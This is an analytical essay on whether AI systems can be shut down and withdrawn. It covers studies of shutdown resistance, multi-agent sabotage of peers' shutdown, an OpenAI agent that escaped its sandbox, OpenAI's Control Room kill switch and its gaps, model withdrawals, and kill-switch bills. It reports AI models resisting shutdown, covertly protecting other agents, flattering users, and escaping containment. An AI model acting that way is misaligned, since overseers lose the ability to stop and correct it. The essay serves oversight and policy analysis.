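These theories describe machines that consistently pursue an objective, and nobody has shown that today's language models do so. Researchers have therefore tested how models respond when their input indicates that a shutdown is coming.

Schlatter and colleagues (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that carrying on would trigger a shutdown. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. All three date from 2025, and newer models are more capable. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only when it was told that the shutdown had priority over everything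 else.

Interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind think unclear instructions explain much of this. When they ran similar tests on three leading models and told the models exactly how to comply, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they told the model that a more capable system would replace it, the opposite of what one would expect from a drive to survive. On this reading, the models had been told to finish a task and given an ambiguous notice about a shutdown, and they prioritized the task.

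That explanation is plausible but only partly reassuring. Schlatter and colleagues found that some models interfered with shutdown in up to 97% of runs despite an explicit instruction not to. Models were also less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) than when it was in the user's message. A firm can word its instructions carefully for a planned shutdown, but in an emergency it may have to stop an agent halfway through a task that a customer has described badly.

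More recent tests have looked at groups of agents. In April 2026, Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* reported that researchers at two University of California campuses had found that leading models would sometimes act to keep other models running. On 23 September, Amelie Knecht, Ulysse Schaller, Christopher Summerfield and Thilo Hagendorff published a larger study, *Shutdown Sabotage Propensities in Multi-Agent Systems*. Financial Express reports that they tested 17 models and saw agents interfere with another agent's shutdown in 38.3% of multi-agent runs, compared with 8.4% of control runs. Interference was more common when there were more agents and when the shutdown was harder to reverse. Telling the agents not to interfere reduced it but didn't eliminate it.

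etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026) explains that Knecht and colleagues gave the agents no task to finish before the shutdown, only an instruction to explore their surroundings. An unfinished task therefore can't explain this result, though it might explain the one with the maths problems. But a strong urge to protect fellow agents also looks unlikely, because the interference almost vanished when the agents had an unrelated task. It was also less frequent when the agent facing shutdown was a stranger, and much less frequent when the setting presented shutdown as routine.

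An agent that has nothing to do except look around, and finds that a companion is about to be shut down for good, may simply continue the story that the setting suggests. Models learn from human writing, and characters in such stories usually try to help. On that reading, the experiment measures how models respond to a dramatic situation, and work in a busy accounts department is much less dramatic. But real agents will sometimes be idle, and a real emergency shutdown isn't routine and would be hard to present as routine. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had a task and still began cooperating in ways nobody had asked for.

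Hagendorff had told the German broadcaster earlier that month, in Deutschlandfunk's *Forscher Hagendorff*, that efforts to make AI follow human goals and ethical rules had been "extremely successful", except in systems of many agents. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, gives some theoretical support for this exception. It shows that agents which would each accept correction on their own can resist it collectively once they take one another's behaviour into account. This could happen without any loyalty between the agents. For example, if two purchasing agents are after the last item in stock, the one that stops to ask its owner will lose it.

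Thorstad warns against drawing conclusions about catastrophe from Schlatter's maths problems, because nothing serious was at stake in those tests. The same warning applies to the newer study, whose 38.3% is an average over artificial situations. Nobody knows the rate in ordinary use. If agents interfered with 38.3% of real shutdowns and always succeeded, the switch would work about 62% of the time. That would satisfy the director who wants to release the model on Monday, who needed about 32%, but not his colleague, who needed 80%. Agents could interfere only if they were able to reach the switch, and as a precaution, *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) keeps it outside the part of the system that learns what to care about.

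## Whether operators can stop a running system

An off-switch that a model can't access works whether or not the model would resist being switched off. The remaining problems are ordinary engineering ones, such as what the switch cuts off, who can use it and how long it takes to work.

There are several ways to turn off a business's invoice agent, and each would leave different things running. The model runs on its developer's computers in a data centre. A separate program on the business's side sends the model each invoice and acts on the reply, using passwords for the business's e-mail and bank accounts. An employee could cancel the job, or the IT department could cancel the passwords. The developer could stop the model from answering anyone, or somebody could cut the power to the data centre.

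### Cancelling one job

The person who started a task can usually cancel it, though not always at once. According to *Cancel AI job*, a help page from the data-analysis company Omni, a queued job stops immediately, a running job finishes its current round of work first, and a job that is delivering its results can't be cancelled. Only a job's owner or an administrator can cancel it, so an employee who notices a colleague's agent misbehaving may have to find one of them.

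A cancellation can also arrive too late. According to a support answer on Microsoft Learn, a machine may already have picked up the task, which then finishes anyway. The advice there is for programmers to keep their own record of cancelled tasks and discard any results that arrive later. Discarding the result is enough for a draft or a summary, but not for a payment, because the money has already left the account.

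Software can also trigger this kind of halt. The monitor that OpenAI added to its model for long tasks can pause a session until the user decides whether to continue. This makes sense when the agent might harm the user, but a user with criminal aims would tell it to continue.

### Control Room

When one of OpenAI's agents in training contacted a public chatbot in September 2026, monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later. But Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours.

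On 9 November OpenAI announced a new system for stopping jobs. Its *Control Room* describes a central service covering all research work in which a model produces output, including training, testing and data processing.

ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) describes how Control Room stops a job. When a researcher starts a job, its code registers with Control Room and receives an identifier linked to an approved safety case (an argument, with evidence, that the job is safe enough to run). The code attaches this identifier to every request it sends to an inference engine, which is the model running on its chips. Before answering, the engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. If a person or a monitoring system has stopped the job, Control Room blocks the request and the engine returns no output, though the job's own code may keep running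 and sending requests.

Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI put the check in the engines because researchers' code is scattered and changes often, while the engines share a few uniform code paths. This is close to Carey's advice that obedience should depend on one small module that engineers can verify. The switch doesn't depend on the job's code working properly or on the model cooperating.

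The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* quotes OpenAI as saying that a job stops making progress within 35 seconds after Control Room receives an instruction to stop it. The delay occurs because the system caches recent permissions for a short time to handle the volume of requests, so a job can continue briefly on a permission that Control Room has already withdrawn. OpenAI wants to reduce the delay to zero.

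If Control Room breaks down or an attacker disables it, the engines reject all requests until it works again, which engineers call *failing closed*. At first OpenAI applied it only to research on frontier models and expected to extend it to other research within days, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. The company also constantly checks for models running outside the system, because Control Room can't stop a job whose engine never requests permission.

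Control Room has no effect on an e-mail that an agent has already sent or a program it has started on another company's server. A thief who copied the model could run it on his own machines without going through Control Room. The system also does not cover ChatGPT's customers. Raj reports that OpenAI serves them through more centralised equipment, which already had tools for taking a model down.

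All the performance figures are OpenAI's own. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the company has not published independent test results, or figures for how often it has used the switch or how many false alarms have stopped a job. A test under normal conditions would also be little evidence that the switch would work when OpenAI most needed it, during an outage like the one its agents caused in early July.

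Even if the 35-second figure always holds, a large group of agents can do a lot in that time. About 1,200 agents working at once, as in the attack on Hugging Face, would do nearly 12 hours of combined work before they all stopped.

### Permissions and network access

A business that buys an agent can't change the developer's inference engines, but it can decide what the agent can access. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published advice on 20 August 2026 that deals mainly with these access decisions. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the advice followed several incidents in which AI models did things nobody had authorised, and that formal guidance will eventually replace it.

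The NCSC wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" rapidly if an agent behaves unexpectedly, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*. Much of its other advice would make that easier. SC Magazine UK reports that the NCSC recommends giving each agent its own identity, with limited, short-lived credentials, and blocking all network connections except those on an approved list.

Suppose an AI agent that handles invoices logs in to the bank with the accountant's password. The business can't lock the agent out without locking her out too, and people will hesitate to do that while she is trying to pay the wages. If the agent has its own login, the IT department can cancel it without affecting hers. If that login also expires every ten minutes and renewing it requires a new check, the damage is limited even when nobody notices anything wrong.

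Cancelling an agent's login may take effect almost at once, but some systems check a password only at the start of a session and let an open session continue. The agent also keeps running after it loses access and can still use anything that doesn't require the login.

Someone also has to be responsible for ordering the halt. DIGIT reports that the NCSC distinguishes between agents that need a person's approval before every action, agents that a person watches and can interrupt, and agents that work without human review. For riskier work, the NCSC recommends human oversight, real-time monitoring and named people or groups who answer for what the agent does. An alert sent to nobody in particular could easily go unread, as OpenAI's warning about the Medicare breach did.

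The NCSC also warns against relying on prompts alone, so telling an agent never to pay an unknown supplier is no substitute for a payment system that blocks such payments. In other guidance, which Greenberg quotes, the NCSC says an agent is "not ready for deployment" if its users can't understand, monitor or contain what it does. A strict reading would rule out every agent built on a current model, since nobody can fully explain how such an agent chooses its actions. Containment is a more practical requirement, because a business can test whether an agent can reach the bank.

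OpenAI now uses similar barriers in its own research. It trains frontier models without live internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Sandboxes limit what each model may do, virtual machines isolate its work from the underlying computer, and an outer barrier cuts the whole computer cluster off from the internet. The company has teams of its strongest models try to break out so that it can find gaps before a model in training does. These exercises are meant to expose gaps like the one September's agent had escaped through, a mistake in the settings for DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses.

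### The whole service and the data centre

A developer that runs every copy of a model can stop serving it to everyone, as Anthropic did with its newest models after the export control order. This stops harmful agents whose owners won't cooperate, but also all the harmless ones. Some agents may continue, because a customer can set up a program to switch to another company's model when the first becomes unavailable. Software that an agent has written also keeps running. If the invoice agent has set up a program that pays a supplier every Friday, the payments will continue.

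After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI ordered a broad halt inside its research clusters. It stopped its frontier models from producing output for any run that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It fairly quickly restored a more limited and secure way of running code, then reviewed the remaining kinds of work one by one to decide which could safely resume. OpenAI says that meeting its stricter security standards has been very costly and has delayed its research. The expense and delay of restarting give companies a reason to put off a broad halt, so a narrower switch is useful partly because people will be more willing to use it.

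The last resort is to cut the power or the network connection to the machines. The data centre's operator controls this, and may be a cloud company rather than the AI developer. To cut the power, the operator also has to disconnect the backup batteries and generators. Cutting the power stops every program on the affected machines, including those of unrelated customers, but any copies of the model in other buildings keep running. How long this takes depends on how many sites are involved and who has to give permission.

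Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, wants shutting off the hardware to be a more dependable last resort. In TechRadar's *Future AI infrastructure will need kill switches built directly into the hardware*, from September 2025, he pointed out that much safety work is in software and assumes that people can shut off the hardware. He called the models "really devious" and wanted to be sure that people could, though he didn't claim that they couldn't. He proposed building real-time kill switches into clusters of AI chips, along with instruments that detect abnormal behaviour.

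### What a delay can cost

Stock markets have dealt with fast automatic systems for much longer than AI companies have, and they use both broad and narrow halts. In the United States, exchanges pause all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls by 7% during the day, and again if the fall reaches 13%. If it reaches 20%, trading stops until the next day. European Union rules in force since 2018 also require each firm that trades by algorithm to have a *kill function*, which lets it immediately cancel all its unfilled orders but doesn't reverse completed trades. The firm must be able to tell which algorithm and which trader or client is behind every order, much as Control Room keeps an identifier for every job.

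Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of American shares, showed in 2012 how expensive a slow halt can be. It had installed new software on only seven of its eight servers. When the market opened on 1 August, orders reaching the eighth started an old, faulty program. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Knight sent more than four million orders in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 from customers, and it eventually lost more than $460 million.

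That is about $10 million a minute, so 35 seconds would have cost Knight about $6 million. The average is rough, because the final loss also depended on the price Knight got for the shares it hadn't meant to buy. The same rate gives an idea of how much the different delays at OpenAI might matter in a system that did damage as quickly as Knight's:

| Delay | Length | Loss at Knight's average rate |
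|---|---|---|
| Control Room's longest delay | 35 seconds | $6 million |
| From September's alert to the first human review | 3 minutes | $31 million |
| From the escape in September to the alert | Up to 15 minutes | $153 million |
| From the alert to the end of the run | About 2.5 hours | $1.5 billion |

Reducing Control Room's 35 seconds to zero would therefore help much less than raising the alert sooner or deciding faster how to respond. Knight's staff lost time by trying to repair the system while it was still trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it had been working, and the old program started running on those as well. Operators who see an agent misbehaving should probably stop it before they look for the cause.

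Knight needed a switch for its own orders and an instruction to use it when something looked wrong. A market-wide halt would not have saved the firm, because the market as a whole hardly moved that day.

Many AI harms also develop more slowly than Knight's losses. When OpenAI replayed the records of the attack on Hugging Face with its new monitoring in place, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, according to Business Today. That was more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face's systems, so even an off-switch that took an hour to work would have stopped them in time. But an attack that the company has already studied is an easy test, and the next group of agents may do something its monitors don't detect.

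### "There is no single plug"

Sceptics are right that an AI system has no single off-switch. The invoice agent depends on a model, a program, several passwords and a bank, and different organisations control them. One developer's off-switch also doesn't affect another developer's model, or downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

A central switch is also a target for attackers. Someone who took over Control Room could let a dangerous job continue, perhaps by giving it the identifier of a job that nobody had stopped. Because the system fails closed, an attacker who could only disable it would still stop OpenAI's research. OpenAI can probably tolerate that, since an interrupted experiment can usually restart from its last saved point. But a hospital that relied on a model to sort urgent cases would be in serious trouble if a faulty switch cut the model off, so it would need staff or simpler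 software ready to take over before it could safely use a switch that fails closed.

A partial stop can still prevent most of the harm. A switch at Knight would have saved the firm hundreds of millions of dollars, even though it would not have stopped any other firm's software. In Gans's model, damage grows in proportion to use, so a switch that always ends 80% of a harmful AI model's use prevents as much damage on average as one that ends all of it 80% of the time, which was enough for the cautious director. A partial stop does little good when one surviving copy can do nearly all the damage.

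Combining several imperfect ways to stop a system also helps. If Control Room and the network barrier each failed one time in five, for unrelated reasons, both would fail only one time in 25. But if both depended on the same alert, they would often fail together, because neither can stop an agent that nobody has noticed.

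## Whether a deployment can be undone

After stopping an agent, operators may still need to take its model out of use and repair what it did. They can usually do both if somebody is willing to pay, and the cost depends heavily on how many people have come to rely on the model. A few effects are permanent.

### The shutdown of June 2026

On Tuesday 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it to defend software against attack. That Friday, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from using either version (Kahn 2026).

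A company that controls every copy of a model can withdraw it worldwide in an evening. The US government's order to suspend access to Fable 5 arrived at 5.21 pm in Washington and took effect at once, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check anyone's nationality in real time, so it cut off all its customers. The outage-tracking service IsDown copied the company's public notice in *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). If the notice's timestamp is in UTC, it corresponds to 8.50 pm in Washington, about three and a half hours after the order. Amazon's cloud service also revoked access for all users in all regions at Anthropic's request, according to IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026).

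Most customers had an easy substitute, because Anthropic's other models kept running. Cosmic, which sells website software, automatically moved its customers' agents to the older Opus 4.8, according to its post *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* (2026). A log kept by IsDown (2026) shows Opus 4.8 returning more errors than usual a little over an hour after the suspension notice. Customers switching to it may have overloaded it, but several Claude models had similar trouble that week.

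Many people had upgraded their subscriptions to try Fable 5, which they could use for only three days, and Anthropic offered partial refunds to those who upgraded between 9 and 14 June, according to VTC News' *Người dùng Claude Fable 5 chật vật đòi tiền từ Anthropic*. Customers in the European Union reported more success in getting their money back, since EU law lets them cancel a digital service within 14 days without giving a reason.

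People who defend computer networks had a more serious complaint. About 100 security professionals, including Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, wrote in an open letter that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify it (Stan, 2026, *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*).

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, about 100 according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after being unavailable for about eighteen days.

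Fable 5 came back with more restrictions. The government had acted after Amazon researchers got the model to point out flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the researchers' technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, and Opus 4.8 answers those instead. The Free Press Journal (2026) reported that subscribers could now spend only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5. Even ending a withdrawal takes some work, since Cosmic's agents stayed on Opus 4.8 unless someone switched them back.

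### OpenAI's two attempts with GPT-4o

OpenAI had already withdrawn a model twice in 2025, with very different results. On 25 April it updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people and praised poor ideas. OpenAI later admitted that the update had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Users complained within days. On 28 April OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about a day, and hardly anyone asked for the flattering one back.

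This reversal was easy because OpenAI still had the old version, everyone used the model through OpenAI's own servers, and nobody had built anything around a three-day-old update. But restoring the old version didn't undo decisions people had made on the flattering version's advice.

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. People had been using GPT-4o for almost 15 months, and some had adjusted their work to its habits or come to treat it as a friend or confidant. Users protested so strongly that OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. Sam Altman acknowledged that people were more attached to particular AI models than to earlier kinds of technology, and that suddenly removing models they relied on had been a mistake. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, after giving two weeks' notice and saying that only 0.1% of users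 still chose it each day.

| | GPT-4o update, April 2025 | GPT-4o, August 2025 | Fable 5, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in use | 3 days | Almost 15 months | 3 days |
| Reason for withdrawal | It flattered users | GPT-5 replaced it | Government order |
| Main substitute | Previous version | GPT-5 | Opus 4.8 |
| What happened next | Stayed withdrawn | Back within days for paying users | Back after about 18 days, more restricted |

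Three cases are too few to prove much, but OpenAI gave in to protests over the model that people had used longest. It had no technical difficulty in removing GPT-4o, but its customers objected, even though GPT-5 was supposed to be better. A company would probably resist such protests if the model were clearly dangerous. If the evidence of danger were disputed, as it usually is at first, protests could easily keep the model in use.

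In the earlier calculation, the cautious director needed at least an 80% chance that the firm would notice a harm and then withdraw the model. Suppose the firm has a 90% chance of noticing the harm and a 95% chance that its off-switch works. If its managers are certain to use it, the chance of withdrawal is about 86%, which is enough. If there is a 10% chance that they will give in to their customers and leave the model running, it falls to about 77%, and she should no longer agree to full release.

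### What nobody can call back

Anthropic and OpenAI could withdraw their models because customers never had copies. Deleting an open-weight model or changing its licence does not affect the copies people have already downloaded, and anyone with a copy can retrain it to remove its safeguards.

Meta learned this in 2023, when it offered its LLaMA model only to approved researchers. About a week later someone posted the weights publicly. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people went on using the model. (Meta later chose to publish the weights of its successors.)

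A developer can still reduce the use of an open model after release. The largest models need expensive hardware, so most people use them through hosting companies, which may agree to drop a dangerous one. Most users will also move to a better model after a year or so. Having fewer users reduces the harm from a model that gives bad medical advice. But it would barely reduce the danger from a model that could help one skilled criminal make a virus, because he would keep his copy.

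Leaks of information can also be permanent, although people can sometimes make the leaked information useless. If an agent exposes a password, the password's owner can change it. If Fable 5 had told a criminal about a flaw in a bank's software, withdrawing Fable 5 wouldn't have erased what he knew, but the bank could have fixed the flaw. Nobody can change a patient's medical history after it leaks, or make a workable recipe for a pathogen stop working. Before deploying an agent, a firm should therefore ask which of the secrets the agent can reach could be replaced.

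Good records make mistakes easier to repair. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get around the safeguards. Similar records would help a business find every payment its invoice agent had made to the wrong supplier. But stored conversations could leak, and Anthropic admits that the policy has real downsides with its customers.

People's skills can disappear more gradually. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that had started using AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. Before the centres introduced AI, doctors found a growth that could become cancerous in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it. The study was observational, so something else, such as a change in workload, may explain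 part of the fall. If AI did cause it, a hospital that switched the system off would give worse care than before it bought the system, at least until its doctors had practised again.

Practice can bring back a doctor's skill, but only if she is still on staff. If a firm replaces its junior accountants with an AI agent, it also loses the people who would have been its senior accountants in ten years. It could hire beginners after withdrawing the agent, but they would need another ten years to gain that experience.

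### Work rebuilt around a model

The invoice agent's customers could easily go back in the first week, while their clerks still had the old forms and knew the suppliers. A year later, some clerks will have left, and other programs may expect data in the form the agent produces. Acemoglu and Lensman simply assume that some sectors can't switch back. In practice, sectors seem to lose that ability through many small decisions like these, none of which looks irreversible at the time.

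Replacing one model with another is also harder than replacing ordinary software. In IT Brew's *AI agents are making vendor switching messier*, Mike Gualtieri of the research firm Forrester warns that a new model may interpret the same instructions differently, even if it comes from the same company. In his example, an agent that sets prices might unexpectedly lower one after a change of model, and the business would sell 10,000 of the item too cheaply before anyone noticed.

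Some companies will have thousands of such agents. Kjell Carlsson of Gartner, another research firm, told IT Brew that people are "not even sure what we need to migrate". The hardest parts to move include models that a company has trained further on its own data, instructions written around one model's quirks, and records of past tests. The longer a business uses a model, the more of these it builds up.

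A customer can keep access to a model and still lose the services built around it. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would withdraw its models from the programming tool Cursor after SpaceX bought Cursor's maker, and proposed doing so about eleven weeks later. IDC (2026) expected programmers to be able to connect Cursor to their own OpenAI accounts, but they would lose the way Cursor chose models for them, handled billing and fitted the models into its product.

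### How long a withdrawal holds

A government might withdraw a model to keep a dangerous ability away from criminals, but this works only until they can get the ability elsewhere. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If a government withdrew a closed model on the day it was released, people could expect to download a comparable open-weight model about four months later, and nobody could withdraw the downloaded copies.

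A withdrawal keeps a model's abilities scarce for less time if the danger takes a while to appear. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach of the Medicare portal. If a developer needed that long to discover that a new model was dangerous, withdrawing it would keep its abilities scarce for only about two more months. That is long enough to patch a browser and get the patch to most of its users, but much too short for every hospital to replace its old computers.

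The four-month gap is an average for general ability, and it may be wider for a particular skill. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. The gap may also grow when a company withdraws its model, if Chinese developers learn from the outputs of American models, as the White House has claimed. They can keep the outputs they have, but they can't collect more from a model that is offline.

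The gap between a withdrawn model and those still available can also be zero. Anthropic tested older and weaker models on the task that had alarmed the government. Several found the same flaws as Fable 5, and every model tested, including Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same code to exploit one of the flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. If the result is right, the June withdrawal gave almost no protection against the technique that had prompted it, though it would have helped if somebody had soon found a way past the rest of Fable 5's safeguards.

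Withdrawing a closed model therefore mainly gives defenders more time, but in June many of them complained that they had lost the model they would have used.

### Can people do without the model?

Optimists can point out that little seems to have broken in June. Within hours, most customers were back on a model they had used the week before. IO+'s *Are we really going to miss Mythos and Fable?* (2026) predicted only a limited economic effect in Europe, since probably no company there had yet built its whole business on the new models. Even after Fable 5 returned, many businesses preferred older, cheaper models. Gizmodo reports that in the financial technology company Ramp's data from 70,000 businesses, Fable 5 brought in 11% of Anthropic's revenue from business customers, far less than Opus 4.8.

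This is good evidence that people can lose the newest model without much trouble. The firm's directors are arguing about a model of this sort, so the evidence supports releasing it on Monday and withdrawing it on Thursday if something goes wrong. The evidence doesn't show that people could do without Opus 4.8, or without every model from one supplier.

Cautious people reply that dependence grows every month, and that the June shutdown happened before much of it had built up. Dagens' *Europe's AI dream hits a US roadblock* reports that the Danish government expects AI to save at least 50 million hours of public-sector work by 2035, equal to the work of about 30,000 full-time employees. If a tenth of that work ran on one model with no substitute, losing the model would immediately leave Denmark short of about 3,000 workers, with no replacements standing by.

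European businesses mostly didn't treat the shutdown as a reason to change suppliers. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* found that they still cared more about performance than about independence from American companies. Each business may be choosing sensibly, since buying a worse model would do little on its own to reduce Europe's dependence. But together their choices make the next withdrawal more disruptive, so a government or developer will hesitate longer before ordering it.

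The optimists are right that a deployment can be undone in a model's first weeks, and probably right that a single model can be withdrawn later, as long as good substitutes exist. Their case is weaker when the substitutes have the same fault. If several companies discovered that their models shared a dangerous fault, switching between them would not help, and customers would have to go back to older software or to people.

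### Making a deployment easier to undo

A developer can limit dependence by releasing a model in stages. Mythos 5 went to few enough organisations that the government could consider their access separately and restore some of it early. Hundreds of millions of people could use Fable 5 within three days of its release, so they all lost it together. If the firm first sold its invoice agent to fifty customers and asked them to keep their old systems for six months, it could withdraw the agent by telephoning them. But it would earn much less in those six months, and a rival might sign up everyone else.

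Customers can keep a second model ready. After the June shutdown, Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security suggested that a business relying on a single model might consider a mix of new, older and open-weight ones, according to IT Brew's *Should companies plan to switch AI models?*. Nobody can take an open-weight model away, which makes it useful as a backup but dangerous in other situations. The second model should preferably come from another supplier, because one supplier's models can fail together. On 23 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, several of Anthropic's remaining models began producing errors at the same time, as The Next Web (2026) reported. Even two suppliers may rent computers from the same cloud company. PYMNTS's *The Cloud Risk CFOs Aren’t Measuring* warns about this kind of hidden dependence in other kinds of software.

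A fallback model also needs testing before anyone depends on it. The software company 6sense keeps a set of tests for its agents and reruns them when it changes the underlying model. For the invoice agent, the business could save a few hundred old bills with the correct payments and check whether the substitute pays them properly. The check would take an afternoon if the tests already existed, but perhaps weeks if someone had to write them during an emergency.

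Contracts can require a supplier to give notice, keep the previous version running and return the customer's data in a usable form. Eleven weeks' notice gives a business time to test a replacement. Fable 5's customers had no notice in June, but no contract could have delayed the government's order. A promise from a bankrupt supplier is also worth little. IT Brew's *What can IT pros do if an AI vendor disappears?* describes a chatbot called Ed, which the Los Angeles school district launched in March 2024. By July the company that built it had furloughed most of its staff, and the chatbot was off.

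The most expensive precaution is to keep staff who can do the work without AI. A business could have its clerks pay invoices by hand one day a month, and a hospital could have its doctors read some scans unaided. This loses part of the saving that justified buying the AI system, so managers will be tempted to drop it after a year without problems. But it is the only one of these precautions that still works if every model has to be withdrawn. A clerk who paid forty invoices by hand on this month's practice day can pay forty more tomorrow, and the business will know how many invoices would be left unprocessed.

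## Who should be able to order a shutdown

In the United States, the company that runs an AI model normally decides whether to shut it down. No federal law gives officials a power designed for ordering a shutdown, and members of Congress disagree about whether one should.

### The export law used in June

The Commerce Department's order of June 2026 relied on export controls, which limit who may receive sensitive American technology. Under these rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, so the department could bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 wherever they lived. The order didn't apply to Americans, so if Anthropic had been able to check its customers' nationality, an American criminal could have gone on using Fable 5.

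Rep. Ted Lieu's office complained in a press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), that the department had to "awkwardly use an export law". The description is fair, because a rule about foreigners suits a technology that the government wants to keep from other countries but is a poor fit for a model that could be dangerous in anybody's hands.

### Two earlier attempts

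At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its most serious risks below a threshold. The companies set their own thresholds and judged for themselves whether they had crossed them. Some newspapers called the promise a kill switch, although nobody outside the companies could order them to stop.

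Later that year California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to completely shut down any model that cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that the bill selected models by size and cost instead of by how people used them, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. The first objection also applies to the two main bills of 2026, which select models by the cost or amount of computing behind them.

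### Four places to put the switch

Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The same day, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, a much longer bill whose eighth section deals with emergency orders. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, introduced the AI Emergency Button Act in September. Article 14 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act already contains a rule about stopping AI systems.

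| | Who must keep a switch | Who decides to use it | When | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Large companies that sell access to very costly AI systems | The company, or the Secretary of Homeland Security | The Secretary may act after a "covered incident" | In committee |
| FRONTIER Act, section 8 | No explicit duty | The Secretary of Commerce | When there is an "imminent catastrophic risk" | In committee; Trahan is rewriting the bill |
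| AI Emergency Button Act | Companies that sell advanced models in the US | The company | When the company thinks it necessary | A senator blocked a fast-track vote in September |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Makers of high-risk AI systems | The person overseeing the system | When that person thinks it necessary | Law, but the duty does not apply yet |

Article 14 covers the everyday supervision of AI systems used for purposes the act classes as high-risk, such as sorting job applications. The person overseeing such a system must be able to bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar. An agent that only pays invoices probably wouldn't count as high-risk. Article 93 is closer to the American bills, because it lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it.

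None of these would let government officials shut down an AI system directly. Even under Lieu and Moran's bill, the company would carry out the order itself, and officials would have no direct access to its servers, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. Officials could inspect the company afterwards to check that it had obeyed.

### What would trigger the Kill Switch Act

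The House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power at ordinary cloud prices. The company must also sell access to such technology and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A new company could therefore release its first frontier model and have no duty to keep an off-switch until the year after its sales reached $500 million. Homeland Security could close this gap, because the bill requires the department to update its definitions every year.

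The Secretary may order a shutdown only after deciding that one of four kinds of covered incident has occurred. The first is interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down. The second is a system hiding a capability, an intention or an action from the software that monitors it. The third is at least ten deaths or at least $100 million of economic damage caused by a system doing something its developer or operator didn't intend. The fourth is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

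Most of these triggers don't require harm, so an official could act against a system that had resisted a shutdown even if it hadn't hurt anyone. But the power to give orders depends on an incident having already happened. If testers found that a model on sale could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, but nobody had yet tried, the Secretary couldn't order its withdrawal. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports the bill, says in the press release that it lets the government act on a "credible risk of catastrophic harm". In the bill's text, though, credible risk appears only as one factor in deciding what a company's switch must be able to do.

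Events during red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, or during "other structured testing" don't count as incidents. This exclusion makes sense because companies would have to report every covered incident within 15 days. Without it, a company would have to report each time its testers provoked a model into resisting a shutdown, and could avoid those reports by not testing.

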